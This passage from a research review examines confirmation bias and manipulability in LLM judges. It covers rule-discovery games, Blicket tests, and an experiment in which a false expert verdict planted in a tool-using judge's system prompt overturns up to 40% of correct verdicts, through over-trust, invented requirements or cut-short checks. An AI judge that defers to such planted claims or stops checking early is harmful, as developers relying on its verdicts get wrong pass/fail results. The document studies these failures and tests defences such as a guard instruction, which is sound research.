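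Some of the other results are hard to interpret. The main text reports that judges giving a direct verdict barely followed the reversed labels, while the appendix describes them as strongly favoring the side the labels pointed to. The two may count differently, one by the summary's position and the other by the label on display. If so, the judges followed wrong labels much as they followed right ones, which would fit the reversals after the reveal. The figures for explanations are also odd, because two explanations of the same verdict should hardly be less alike than unrelated texts. When the verdict stayed the same, the explanations differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical and unrelated texts would score about 0.5.

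Labels had little effect under Proof-Before-Preference partly because the judges nearly always called a tie, which was the right answer for these pairs. Tapwal and colleagues also compared language-model summaries with clearly worse extractive ones, but they don't say which protocol the judges used, so it is unclear whether judges using Proof-Before-Preference would still pick a winner when one summary is better. They give no confidence intervals, and their judges had no tools.

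A judge with tools could follow the same order by recording its checks and their results before it states a verdict. That would stop it from rewriting the evidence afterwards, but a judge that already favors one side could still choose checks to suit that side. Preventing that requires hiding the verdict from whatever chooses the checks, which a later section covers.

### Counting reversals

Developers can test their own judge without access to its activations. They need a set of items with known correct verdicts, preferably with many that the judge is likely to get wrong. They first run the judge with its usual prompt but without tools and record its provisional verdict. If the judge normally reasons, it should reason here too, because an immediate verdict may differ from the one it has reached by the time it starts to check. They then run the judge with tools in a separate session and record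 the final verdict.

The second session should leave out the provisional verdict, because including it could change the result. *The Last Word Often Wins* reports that models given a completed chain of reasoning tend to take its stated answer without working through the steps again.

Suppose the judge's provisional verdict is right on 160 of 200 items, and its checks then correct 12 of the 40 wrong verdicts but change 4 of the right ones to wrong.

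| | Final verdict right | Final verdict wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional verdict right | 156 | 4 | 160 |
| Provisional verdict wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. The checks caught 12 of 40 errors, or 30%, and spoiled 4 of 160 right verdicts, or 2.5%. If $p$ is the provisional accuracy, $c$ the share of errors caught and $s$ the share of right verdicts spoiled, the final accuracy is

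$$p + (1-p)c - ps = 0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.30 - 0.80 \times 0.025 = 0.84$$

The checks would bring no gain if they spoiled 7.5% of the right verdicts, because right verdicts outnumber wrong ones four to one. Findeis and colleagues reported only the accuracy with and without tools, which doesn't show how many right verdicts the checks spoiled. The same gain of four points could come from 8 corrections and no spoiled verdicts, or from 30 corrections and 22 spoiled verdicts, and a judge with the second pattern needs a different repair.

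These figures are uncertain because the counts are small. If checks were as likely to spoil a verdict as to correct one, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time, so 200 items leave some doubt that the checks help at all. With 400 items and the same proportions, that would fall to about 0.7%. The 30% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 45%. Some reversals will also be random, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same input. Running the judge twice without tools and counting how often its verdict changes shows how many reversals to expect from chance alone.

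The 28 uncaught errors are the most informative about bias, but a low catch rate does not prove bias, because the tools may have been unable to expose some of the faults. Developers can run a fixed set of strong checks, written without seeing the judge's verdict, on the same 40 items. A judge that caught 12 errors did well if those checks expose only 15, but missed many it could have found if they expose 35.

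Developers can then use the transcripts to find where the judge went wrong. If a check contradicted the verdict and the judge kept it anyway, the judge probably misread or underweighted the result. If no check contradicted the verdict, the judge chose weak checks or stopped too soon. Developers can also compare errors the judge made confidently with errors it made hesitantly, but even an unbiased judge should correct fewer of the confident ones, because a strong belief should take stronger evidence to overturn. A failed test with a valid expected output is usually strong enough, so keeping a verdict of "correct" after one is a much clearer sign of bias than a low reversal rate.

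## Do language models choose tests that fit what they already believe?

In a rule-discovery game, the player states its current guess before each test, so researchers can compare every test with the belief behind it.

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, tested whether intelligent adults look for evidence against their own ideas. He gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the hidden rule they followed, which was increasing numbers. The students wrote down more triples with a reason for each, heard whether each one fit, and announced a rule when they felt highly confident. Six were right on their first announcement, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule. Those who were wrong had tried an average of 3.7 triples before announcing, compared with 8.0 for those who were right. After hearing that a rule was wrong,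 students still chose a next triple that fit it more than half the time.

Wason also divided the number of triples incompatible with a student's reasons by the number compatible with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong, 15 of whom had no incompatible triples. He compared each triple with all the reasons a student had given so far, so his ratio also rises when a student drops one idea and tests another. Studies of language models compare each test only with the latest guess, so their ratios are not directly comparable to his.

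### Forty-five rounds of guessing and testing

Jhaveri and colleagues ran 80 games with each model. A game opens with a triple of numbers that fits four different rules, including the hidden one. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the second number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". In each of 45 rounds, the model guesses the rule, proposes a triple and is told whether the triple fits the hidden rule. It gets no feedback on its guesses and wins if any of them is right.

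The researchers classify each test by having a coding model turn the player's latest guess into a short Python function, then running that function on the proposed triple. The test is compatible if the function returns true and incompatible if false. A hand check confirmed 197 of 200 classifications. The stated guess is also a reasonable record of what the model believes. When the researchers had Qwen3-8B state its guess again from the same point in a game, about 82% of the new guesses matched the original.

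In one example game, the opening triple is 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even. The player guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It tests 2, 4, 4, which fits the guess, and the answer is yes. It keeps the guess and tests 4, 6, 6, and the answer is yes again. After two rounds, it has the same wrong guess and two results that seem to support it.

The triple 2, 4, 6 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the guess but still gets a yes. The triple 1, 3, 3, a compatible test, would also have exposed it, because it fits the guess but gets a no. The player's error was using only even numbers, which the ratio does not measure.

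The table shows the results with a plain prompt. It covers eight models, all now old, in eleven setups. Three of the models played both with and without thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Thinking mode | Games won | Won on the first guess, before any test | Incompatible tests per compatible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 6% | 1% | 0.35 |
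| Qwen3-8B | on | 21% | 9% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 23% | 18% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | on | 34% | 13% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 33% | 23% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 41% | 15% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | off | 21% | 5% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | off | 11% | 11% | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | on | 35% | 8% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | on | 50% | 11% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | on | 73% | 9% | 0.66 |

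The model made more compatible tests than incompatible ones in every setup. The lowest ratio of incompatible to compatible tests was 0.14, or about seven compatible tests for each incompatible one.

Thinking mode raised the Qwen models' wins by 9 to 15 percentage points, yet their ratios fell. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that reduced confirmation bias did not cause the gains. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B won 23% of games on its first guess, before running any test, and 45 rounds of testing added only 10 points. With thinking, it won fewer games on its first guess, but testing added 26 points. GPT-4o won no more games after its first guess. Models that reason at length seem to learn more from each result, even when they choose tests that suit their guess.

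Across models and prompts, a higher ratio went with more wins, but this is weak evidence that compatible testing causes losses. The ratio pools the tests from all games, and a lost game contributes 45 of them, while Gemini's wins took about 11 on average. A player stuck on a wrong guess will keep testing it, so a low ratio may partly result from being stuck. The hidden rules also differ in how many triples they allow, which the ratio doesn't account for. Seven in eight triples contain at least one odd number, but only about one in 11,000 of the triples in the allowed range consists entirely of cubes. When the hidden rule is that narrow, a guess can easily be too broad, and compatible tests are then the useful ones, as Klayman and Ha showed.

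### Word games with a rule that is always broader

Bertolazzi and colleagues used words instead of numbers in their games because the 2-4-6 puzzle is very likely in models' training data. They designed the games to make first guesses too narrow. The player sees three items such as "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which come from a narrow category (vertebrates), and has to find a broader one (animals). It has 20 turns, and on each it either tests three new items or guesses the category. A separate session of the same model gives the feedback and labels each test by whether the player meant to confirm its hypothesis or challenge it.

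Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat had the highest win rate, 75%, and 27% of its tests were confirming. Models without extended reasoning won 33% to 41% of their games, and 66% to 82% of their tests were confirming. GPT-5-Nano won only 12% despite using extended reasoning. Models with a higher share of confirming tests tended to win less often (rank correlation −0.78).

Bertolazzi and colleagues then fitted a regression to all 1,200 games, allowing for differences in the models' general strength. For an average model and a game with no detected error in the feedback, the probability $P$ of winning depends on the share $b$ of confirming tests:

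$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = 1.955 - 4.148\,b$$

Such a model would win about 71% of games if a quarter of its tests were confirming, and about 24% if three quarters were. The same pattern appears within single models. About 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were confirming in the games it won, and about 50% in those it lost.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the tests, because the regression does not control for how hard each hidden category was. Most models won 30% or fewer of the games where the category was "artifact", meaning any man-made object. Those games also had the highest share of confirming tests. A hard category may make a model more likely to lose and also make it harder to come up with a challenging test.

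A player can choose challenging tests and still lose, as GPT-5.2-Chat did in one game. The category was "artifact", and the opening items were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. The model's first hypothesis was devices that use coils. It tested capacitors, resistors and diodes, learned that they fit, and widened its hypothesis to electrical components. It then tested a gear, a spring and a pulley, which also fit. These were good tests, but the model jumped to "tangible physical objects", which was wrong, and then began to consider syllables and spelling.

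On the twelfth turn of one game, GPT-5.2-Chat tested "chair", "car" and "computer" under the hypothesis that the words contain the letter "o". When told that the items fit the hidden category, it guessed the spelling rule because all three words supposedly contain an "o", though only "computer" does. By turn 14 it had also been told that a desk, a sofa and a lamp fit, and that rock, tree and river as a set did not, but it never guessed "man-made objects". Of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, 92% included at least one hypothesis about the spelling, sound or form of the words. Nine of its fourteen tests in this game were meant to challenge the hypothesis, but that ratio can't show whether a player has run out of sensible hypotheses or misread the items in its own test.

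### Choosing evidence and reading it

A player that loses may have chosen poor tests or drawn the wrong conclusion from good ones. The Blicket test, which developmental psychologists devised for children, can distinguish these two failures. Some of the objects on a table are "blickets", which can switch on a machine. Under an OR rule, any one blicket switches it on, while an AND rule requires all of them at once. A player who assumes an OR rule can test the objects one at a time. If the rule is AND and there are two blickets, the machine stays off every time, and the player may conclude that there are no blickets.

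*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. A model could take up to 32 steps, putting objects on the machine or taking them off, and then had to name the blickets. The models, all now old, did worse on AND rules than on OR rules across families, sizes and prompts. A program that always took the action with the highest expected information solved both kinds perfectly, so the AND rules were not inherently harder. Some models, including Gemma 3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model, at times ruled out hypotheses more slowly than a player that acted at random. The amount of information a model had gathered predicted its accuracy better than did the number of different combinations it had tried.

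The researchers then gave every model the same records of someone else's tests. All the models did better with the ideal program's record of an eight-object AND game than with GPT-4o's record, so poor testing had lowered their accuracy. But only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse on AND rules than on OR rules, although the evidence was conclusive for both. A judge that both chooses poor tests and draws wrong conclusions from the results would gain from a list of strong checks written by someone else, but would still misjudge some candidates after running them.

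GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned their preference for OR rules from text written by human adults, who show the same preference in experiments where four-year-olds don't. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), a later comparison, complicates this explanation by attributing the adults' earlier failures to experiments that showed them evidence without letting them test anything. Language models did not consistently do better when they chose their own tests, and on AND rules they still did worse than the best human explorers.

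### Changing the tests with prompts and training

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick one feature of an example and test a triple that is opposite in that respect. If the example's numbers go up, the model might try numbers that go down. Dual-Goal tells the model to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all other triples, called MED. The model then gets "DAX" or "MED" as feedback instead of "yes" or "no". This may help because a triple that breaks the player's guess becomes an example of something the player is trying to understand.

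The table gives simple averages over the six setups with thinking mode and the five without it.

| | Games won, thinking on | Ratio, thinking on | Games won, thinking off | Ratio, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

The paper's abstract reports that the instructions raised rule discovery from 42% to 56% on average. Those averages hold only for the six setups with thinking mode, averaged over both instructions. Across all eleven setups, rule discovery rose from about 32% to 39%. Without thinking mode, neither instruction changed the ratio significantly, and Dual-Goal lowered the win rate. Qwen3-32B's win rate fell from 33% to 10%, and all of its remaining wins came on the first guess. Asking for two rules and a strict output format may be too much for a model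 that can't reason first.

A further experiment makes it somewhat less clear why the instructions work. In shorter games, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen models, all in thinking mode, a list of the possible rules and said that each was equally likely. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05, but one model's win rate stayed at 79% and the other's rose only from 77% to 79%. The smallest model's win rate rose more, from 69% to 78%. The researchers attribute the small gains to the simpler game, which left less room for improvement. Another possible explanation is that the instruction helps mainly by making a model think of rules it had overlooked, so a model that already has the list gains little from running more incompatible tests.

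The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose fits this second explanation. They sample several different hypotheses from the model, weight them equally, and prompt it to choose actions that rule out as many as possible. This significantly reduced the preference for OR rules without requiring the model to try to disprove the hypothesis it favors. A judge could do something similar by listing the ways a program might be wrong before running any tests.

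Jhaveri and colleagues also tested whether models could learn the behavior and keep it without the instruction. They recorded the tests that a model chose under Think-in-Opposites, then trained the same model or a smaller one to produce those tests with only the plain prompt. Qwen3-32B's win rate rose from 41% to 64% after training on its own tests. Qwen3-8B's rose from 21% to 35% after training on its own tests, a gain just short of statistical significance, and to 59% after training on the larger model's. But training Qwen3-8B on tests that the larger model had chosen with the plain prompt also raised its win rate, to 44%, without significantly changing its ratio, so part of what the small model learned was how to choose better tests in general.

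They then tested the trained models on different tasks. In a version of the Blicket test, Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 77% with training, but the untrained model scored 86% with Think-in-Opposites in its prompt. Qwen3-8B went only from 32% to 34%, which could easily be chance. On contest mathematics, where the models had up to five more attempts after a wrong answer, the smaller model gained more. Qwen3-8B's final score rose from 33% to 60% on AIME 2025 and from 30% to 40% on Beyond AIME, both statistically significant. Qwen3-32B's gains, from 73% to 80% and from 52% to 54%, were not significant.

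The mathematical result is encouraging but is limited evidence about judges. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. The researchers also told the model each time that its answer was wrong, whereas a judge gets no such feedback on its provisional verdict. The training may have helped the models look for a new approach after learning they were wrong, without making them more likely to look for evidence that they were wrong.

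### How far the games resemble judging

Players in these games favor tests that agree with beliefs they formed themselves, which is direct evidence for the first step of a biased judging run, choosing what to check. The effect sizes measured in the games don't carry over to judges, because the games differ from judging in several ways.

The hidden rules are mostly broad by design, so players usually correct their guesses through incompatible tests. A judge has no incompatible tests to run on the claim that a program is correct, so the ratio can't measure how well the judge tests that claim.

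Players in these games also get much more reliable feedback than a judge does. In the number and Blicket games, the feedback is always true. In the word games, the model giving feedback made some mistakes, but most models agreed with a human annotator 85% to 95% of the time, and the errors had no detectable effect on who won. A judge often has to decide for itself whether an output is right, as with the date 05/06/2023, or whether a web page is reliable. The games therefore probably understate the harm from misreading results, although the player that found an "o" in "chair" misread even a simple one.

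In these games, the model also has no candidate to judge. A tidy program or a confident explanation can give a judge both a verdict and reasons for it, and the experiments leave out any influence that might have.

Jhaveri and colleagues also made their players test for 45 rounds, while a judge can stop whenever it is satisfied, and most of Wason's students stopped too soon. The word games let a player choose when to guess, but a player that guesses wrong loses only a turn and learns of the mistake, whereas a judge's verdict is usually final. Llama 4 Maverick, which had one of the highest shares of confirming tests, made about seven guesses per game and seems to have relied on being told when it was wrong.

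The games most resemble judging when the judge has found a fault and is working out how far it extends. Suppose a program calculates shipping fees, and the judge notices a wrong fee for an order to Canada. If it concludes that the program mishandles Canadian orders, testing more of them will confirm this. To discover that the program gets every foreign fee wrong, the judge has to test orders to other countries. The verdict of "incorrect" stands either way, but a developer who acts on the judge's report would fix the Canadian fees and leave the others wrong.

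## What happens when a tool-using judge is told the answer first?

Brown and colleagues' experiment is closer to ordinary judging than the rule-discovery games are, because their judges used tools to assess real work. The judges first read a verdict that supposedly came from someone else.

### The experiment

Each candidate was the log of an AI agent's attempt at a task, and the judge had to decide whether the agent had completed it. The judge could read the whole log and inspect what the agent had left behind by running code, querying a database or opening files. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two models whose parameters anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. They assessed about 980 attempts from five datasets. Three come from *AJ-Bench* by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) and cover database changes, file organization and web research. The other two are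 Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real bugs in software projects. SWE-bench Verified supplies about half of the attempts.

Each judge assessed every attempt three times without a hint, and the majority verdict counted. It then assessed the attempt three more times with one sentence, the cue, added to its system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before anything else). The cue described a made-up expert review that always contradicted the judge's majority verdict. If the judge had passed the attempt, the cue stated that a domain expert had reviewed it "in a pre-screening pass" and had confidently found some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed it, the cue stated that the expert had found every requirement met.

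A flip is harmful when the cue changes a correct verdict to a wrong one, and helpful when it changes a wrong verdict to a correct one. The cue always contradicted the judge's earlier verdict, so it was true exactly when that verdict was wrong.

Shi and colleagues had human annotators label most of the web research answers, although Brown and colleagues describe the correct verdicts as coming from deterministic verifiers, programs that check an attempt by fixed rules. The SWE-bench Verified labels can be wrong. The audit in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 problems, which OpenAI had picked because one of its models did not solve them consistently. Many of those tests reject programs that work. If a judge rightly passes such a program, the experiment counts the verdict as wrong. If a cue then leads the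 judge to reject the program, the experiment counts the change as a helpful flip.

### Verdicts overturned and verdicts corrected

The rates in this table come from adding up the paper's raw counts over the five datasets. The second-to-last column gives a judge's accuracy if the cue appears only where it is false, and the last column gives its accuracy if the cue contradicts every verdict, right or wrong.

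| Judge | Accuracy, no cue | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Accuracy, false cues only | Accuracy, every verdict contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 50.5% | 62.8% |

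The cue overturned some of every judge's correct verdicts on every dataset. The abstract's figure of "up to 40%" matches Opus 4.7's average over the five datasets. The share overturned for a single judge and dataset ranged from 3% (Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified) to 77% (Qwen on the database tasks, 36 of only 47 verdicts).

Opus was the most accurate judge without the cue and the least accurate with false cues. A developer who chose a judge by its accuracy without the cue would therefore have chosen the one that false cues mislead most. Sonnet's advantage may come partly from favoring its own work, since it had produced the attempts in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. But on the three AJ-Bench datasets, whose attempts came from various models, the cue overturned 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and 40% of Opus's.

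All four judges flipped wrong verdicts more often than right ones, 1.5 times as often for GPT-OSS and 3 times as often for Sonnet. A judge that always adopted the cued answer would flip both equally often. Either the evidence still made the judges less likely to accept a false cue, or they held their wrong verdicts less firmly to begin with.

Brown and colleagues suggest that judges resist the cue better when they can verify the work by running it, as in SWE-bench Verified. Their counts give this mixed support. Sonnet and Qwen had low harmful flip rates there, but Opus's rate of 37% was about the same as on the other datasets. GPT-OSS's rate was 36% on SWE-bench Verified and only 6% on web research, where a judge has no program to run.

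Some of these flips would probably have happened without a cue. If a judge gets a difficult attempt right in 80% of runs, its majority verdict over three runs will be wrong about 10% of the time, so a second set of three runs can overturn the first by chance. In one of the paper's examples, the three runs without the cue had split two to one. Brown and colleagues don't report a second set of uncued runs, which would show how often this happens.

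Chance can't explain a rate like 38%, but it matters for the weaker cue, a remark from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent might not have finished. This cue overturned 8% of all correct verdicts, or 11% when each combination of judge and dataset counts equally, compared with 26% and 31% for the expert cue. The hedged remark is closer to what a judge might meet in practice, such as a colleague's passing comment, so the uncertainty affects the figure developers most need.

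### Which cues move a judge most

To compare cues, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a different task, which was to read failed attempts and mark which of seven or nine listed kinds of error each contained. The cue claimed that the attempt contained the listed errors. They measured the share of previously unmarked errors that Sonnet marked once it had the cue. For example, if it marked 2 of 9 without the cue and 5 with it, the share would be 3 of 7, or 43%.

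| What varied | Share of remaining errors marked |
|---|---|
| Wording | Errors stated as fact 65%; instruction to treat the attempt as having them 46%; request to verify them 22–24% |
| Source | Domain expert 80%; reviewer 69%; no source 62%; automated checker 54%; earlier language-model judge 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely" 62%; "likely" 41%; "appearing to" 35%; "possibly" 22% |
| Position | System prompt 77%; message after the log 66%; one line at the end of the log 43% |

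These errors had no answer key, and an agent that failed must have made some. When a cue only asked Sonnet to verify errors, the extra ones it marked may therefore be real errors it had missed. The much larger shift after a flat assertion is harder to justify, since the agent's attempt was the same. A sentence that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as neutral filler.

Claims attributed to an automated checker or another language model had less effect than the same claims with no stated source. A developer who has to pass on a cheaper model's label could therefore reduce its influence by naming where it came from and phrasing it as something to check. Recorded verdicts can also sway a model that has no tools. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that switching the decisions on near-identical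 past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals of borderline requests by 30 to 55 points.

The direction of the cue also mattered. On the original pass-or-fail question, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success on four of the five datasets. The rates were 53% and 14% for web research, and 28% and 5% for Terminal-Bench 2.0. This may be because claims of failure are harder to refute. The judge has to establish that every requirement is met, including ones the task states loosely, whereas it can refute a claim of success by finding a single fault.

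The pattern reversed on SWE-bench Verified, with 21% for false failure and 36% for false success. Brown and colleagues suspect that its attempts often include passing tests that the agent ran, which are hard to dismiss. They also note that this widely used benchmark may have appeared in models' training data.

### Finding the right answer and dropping it

A harmful flip can come from a bad choice of checks or a bad reading of good ones. To tell these apart, Brown and colleagues had three language models compare the log of each flipped run with the same judge's log without the cue. By majority vote, the models assigned each flip to one of three causes:

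- Over-trust, in which the judge reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to match the cue.
- Hallucination, in which the judge invented evidence, or a requirement the task never set.
- Under-investigation, in which the judge searched less well than before and stopped at the first sign that the cue was right.

Only under-investigation is a fault in choosing checks. Over-trust is a fault in weighing them.

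A database task gives the clearest example of over-trust. An agent had to add 200 customer records to a table. Without the cue, the judge counted the new rows, checked the range of their ID numbers, confirmed that the required fields were empty, and compared individual records with the source data. It passed the attempt with a confidence of 0.99. When told that an expert had verified failure, the judge ran the same kinds of checks, got the same results, and wrote that "the database evidence is clear". It then ran three more checks to reconcile this with the expert's claim and found nothing wrong, but marked the attempt as failed with a confidence of 0.70, saying that it deferred to the expert.

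These checks were diagnostic, since a migration with missing rows would have given a different count. The likelihood ratio shows how much weight the judge put on the cue instead. A 0.99 probability of success is odds of 99 to 1, and a 0.70 confidence in failure leaves odds of success at 0.43 to 1. Moving from one to the other takes a ratio of about 230. The judge would have to believe that the expert reports failure 230 times as often for failed migrations as for successful ones. Some deference to an expert is reasonable, and the judge could not know that this one was invented, but few human reviewers are that reliable. (A model's stated confidence is itself rough, so the figure only shows the scale.)

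In another database task, the judge given the cue investigated too little. An agent had to analyze a company database with 300,024 employees, but it built its own 12-row tables and analyzed those instead. Without the cue, the judge made 30 tool calls. It counted the rows in the real tables, saw that the agent had ignored them, and looked up an employee who had held one job title in the real data and four in the agent's. It scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When told that the work met every requirement, the judge began with the same checks and saw the real tables in the same listing. It then counted the rows in the agent's own salary table, found 12, and stopped after 11 calls with a score of 95.

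The checks the judge did run confirmed that the agent's output was well formed. This would have been equally true of real and invented data, so the checks had a likelihood ratio of about 1 on whether the data was real. The judge also noticed that the agent seemed to have made up the source data, but gave this too little weight, calling it a minor concern.

According to the three models, over-trust caused 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's. Under-investigation caused 11% for the two Claude judges together and 23% for all four judges. The open-weight judges' flips were split more evenly among the three causes. Hallucination accounted for 33% of flips when the judge had to decide whether the task was complete, but 11% to 19% on looser questions, such as how robust a program is. This may be because a judge can lower the score on a looser question without inventing anything.

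Human annotators checked these labels on 97 harmful flips from the pass-or-fail question, without seeing the models' answers. They attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The models agreed with them on 74% of cases but labeled 26 flips as hallucination, while the humans labeled 9. Brown and colleagues write that the models recognized 53 of 59 cases of over-trust (90%), but 73% of 97 is 71 cases, which would make the recognition rate about 75%. The true share of over-trust is therefore probably higher than the share in the models' labels.

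The share of flips labeled under-investigation may understate biased checking, because each flip gets only one label. In a text-editing task, the judge confirmed that the agent's output matched the expected file exactly. It then kept inspecting, guessed what the expert had probably objected to, and cut the score from 100 to 88 because some of the agent's commands were not "meaningful", though the task never required them to be. The models labeled this flip as hallucination, but the cue had also changed what the judge was looking for. A judge can search at length for a fault that would justify the verdict it was given.

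The paper is inconsistent about which Opus model these shares describe. It names Opus 4.7 almost everywhere, but its introduction attributes the 75% to Opus 4.6, and an appendix on the sample for this analysis also lists Opus 4.6. The judge's described settings fit 4.7, because it did not accept the temperature setting (which controls how random the output is), and OpenRouter, a service for accessing many models, lists the removal of that setting among the changes in 4.7. We can therefore safely attribute the flip counts to Opus 4.7, but the 75% could belong to either model, because both mentions of 4.6 concern the causes of flips.

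### More checking and more flips

When given the cue, the two Claude judges made harmful flips more often in longer runs. The correlation between the number of turns and a harmful flip was 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet. The correlation was negative for the open-weight judges, at −0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen. Brown and colleagues infer that prompting a Claude judge to look harder can't fix the problem.

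The correlations don't establish that. They are weak, and the judges chose how long to investigate. A hard or ambiguous attempt may take more turns and also make it easier for the cue to sway the judge. A conflict between the cue and the evidence can also lengthen a run, as in the 200-row migration, where the judge ran its last three checks because it had noticed the contradiction. The figures also pool datasets with different flip rates, and only two of the five had a limit on tool calls.

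Shi and colleagues did vary the number of turns, though for a judge without a cue. When they raised the turn limit for DeepSeek-V3.2 on several of their datasets, its F1 score, which penalizes both wrongly passed and wrongly failed attempts, rose each time, and it rose most when the limit had been low. Testing whether more checking also helps a judge with a false verdict in its prompt would require repeating the experiment with a cue.

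### Four ways to blunt the cue

Brown and colleagues tested four mitigations on Sonnet. The guard instruction was one line warning that any earlier review in the input might be unreliable or adversarial and telling the judge to decide from the evidence. The evidence checklist made the judge derive the requirements from the task and cite something it had observed for each. The learned skill was a page of advice distilled from the judge's past runs, including advice to ignore sign-offs by experts. In the sufficiency gate, a second pass without tools reviewed every "fail" and overturned any that cited no specific failure.

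The last column of the table applies their rates to 1,000 hypothetical attempts, assuming the judge gets 750 right on its own and the cue contradicts it every time.

| Mitigation | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Net loss of correct verdicts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 60 |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% | 8 |
| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | 28 |
| Sufficiency gate | 16% | 29% | 48 |
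| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 73 |

The 18% in the first row is well above the 11% from Sonnet's raw counts, but close to the 17% from averaging across its five datasets. In the raw counts, Sonnet's helpful and harmful flips nearly cancel out, so the net losses are useful for comparing the mitigations with each other but are a poor measure of the absolute damage.

The pattern fits over-trust. A checklist that asks for evidence does little for a judge that already has it, and here the checklist prevented more helpful flips than harmful ones. The gate can act only on a verdict of "fail", so it leaves false approvals alone, and a judge can usually cite something to justify a failure. The guard instruction, which changes how much weight the judge gives the cue, worked best. Some of the remaining 5% may be ordinary variation between runs.

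Brown and colleagues warn that these results are optimistic because they wrote the guard instruction and the skill knowing what the cue would be. The mitigations also suppressed corrections, which fell from 30% to 12% under the guard instruction. They argue that a judge should learn to credit an earlier verdict only when its own investigation confirms it, since ignoring every earlier verdict throws away useful information.

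Their best example is a web research task in which an agent claimed that a film director's published list of favorites included *Fanny and Alexander*. The site blocked the judge's access to the list. Without the cue, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the attempt. With a cue that the attempt had failed, it ran the diagnostic check it had skipped, finding an archived copy of the list and seeing that the film wasn't on it.

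About 33% of helpful flips involved a new check of this kind. In 29%, the judge just adopted a cue that happened to be right, and in the other 38% it reread evidence it already had. Worse investigation was involved in a smaller share of harmful flips (23%), so Brown and colleagues conclude that the cue slightly encouraged checking overall. But there were more harmful flips (730) than helpful ones (477). If those shares held for all of them, there would be about 157 cases of better checking and 168 of worse.

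How much a judge loses by ignoring earlier verdicts depends on how good they are. In this experiment the cue contradicted the judge every time, so it was right only when the judge was wrong, about a quarter of the time. Let $q$ be the share of disagreements in which the note is right. Without a mitigation, the judge gains $0.30q$ in corrections and loses $0.18(1-q)$ in harmful flips. With the guard instruction, it gains $0.12q$ and loses $0.05(1-q)$. The two come out equal when

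$$0.18q = 0.13(1-q), \quad\text{so}\quad q \approx 0.42$$

On these figures, the guard instruction is worth having unless the note is right in more than 42% of the cases where it contradicts the judge. A careful human reviewer might be right that often, but a cheap first-pass screening model might not. Developers can estimate this share, $q$, for their own pipeline from a sample of disagreements. They can also avoid choosing whether to include the instruction by letting the judge finish its checks before it sees anyone else's verdict, which a later section covers.

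### An expert's verdict and the judge's own

In this experiment, the cue contradicted the verdict the judge had reached by itself, and a harmful flip meant that the judge gave up a correct verdict for someone else's. This is nearly the opposite of a judge sticking to its first impression. It resembles the behavior of the summary judges in Tapwal and colleagues' study, most of which dropped their verdicts once they saw a new label.

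Over-trust, the most common failure here, has no direct counterpart in a judge that starts with only its own provisional verdict, because that judge has nobody to defer to. The 38% and 11% figures therefore can't serve as estimates of how often such a judge misleads itself. It could do so less often, since it has no authority to trust over its evidence, or more often, since it has already produced arguments for its verdict, whereas the cue came with none.

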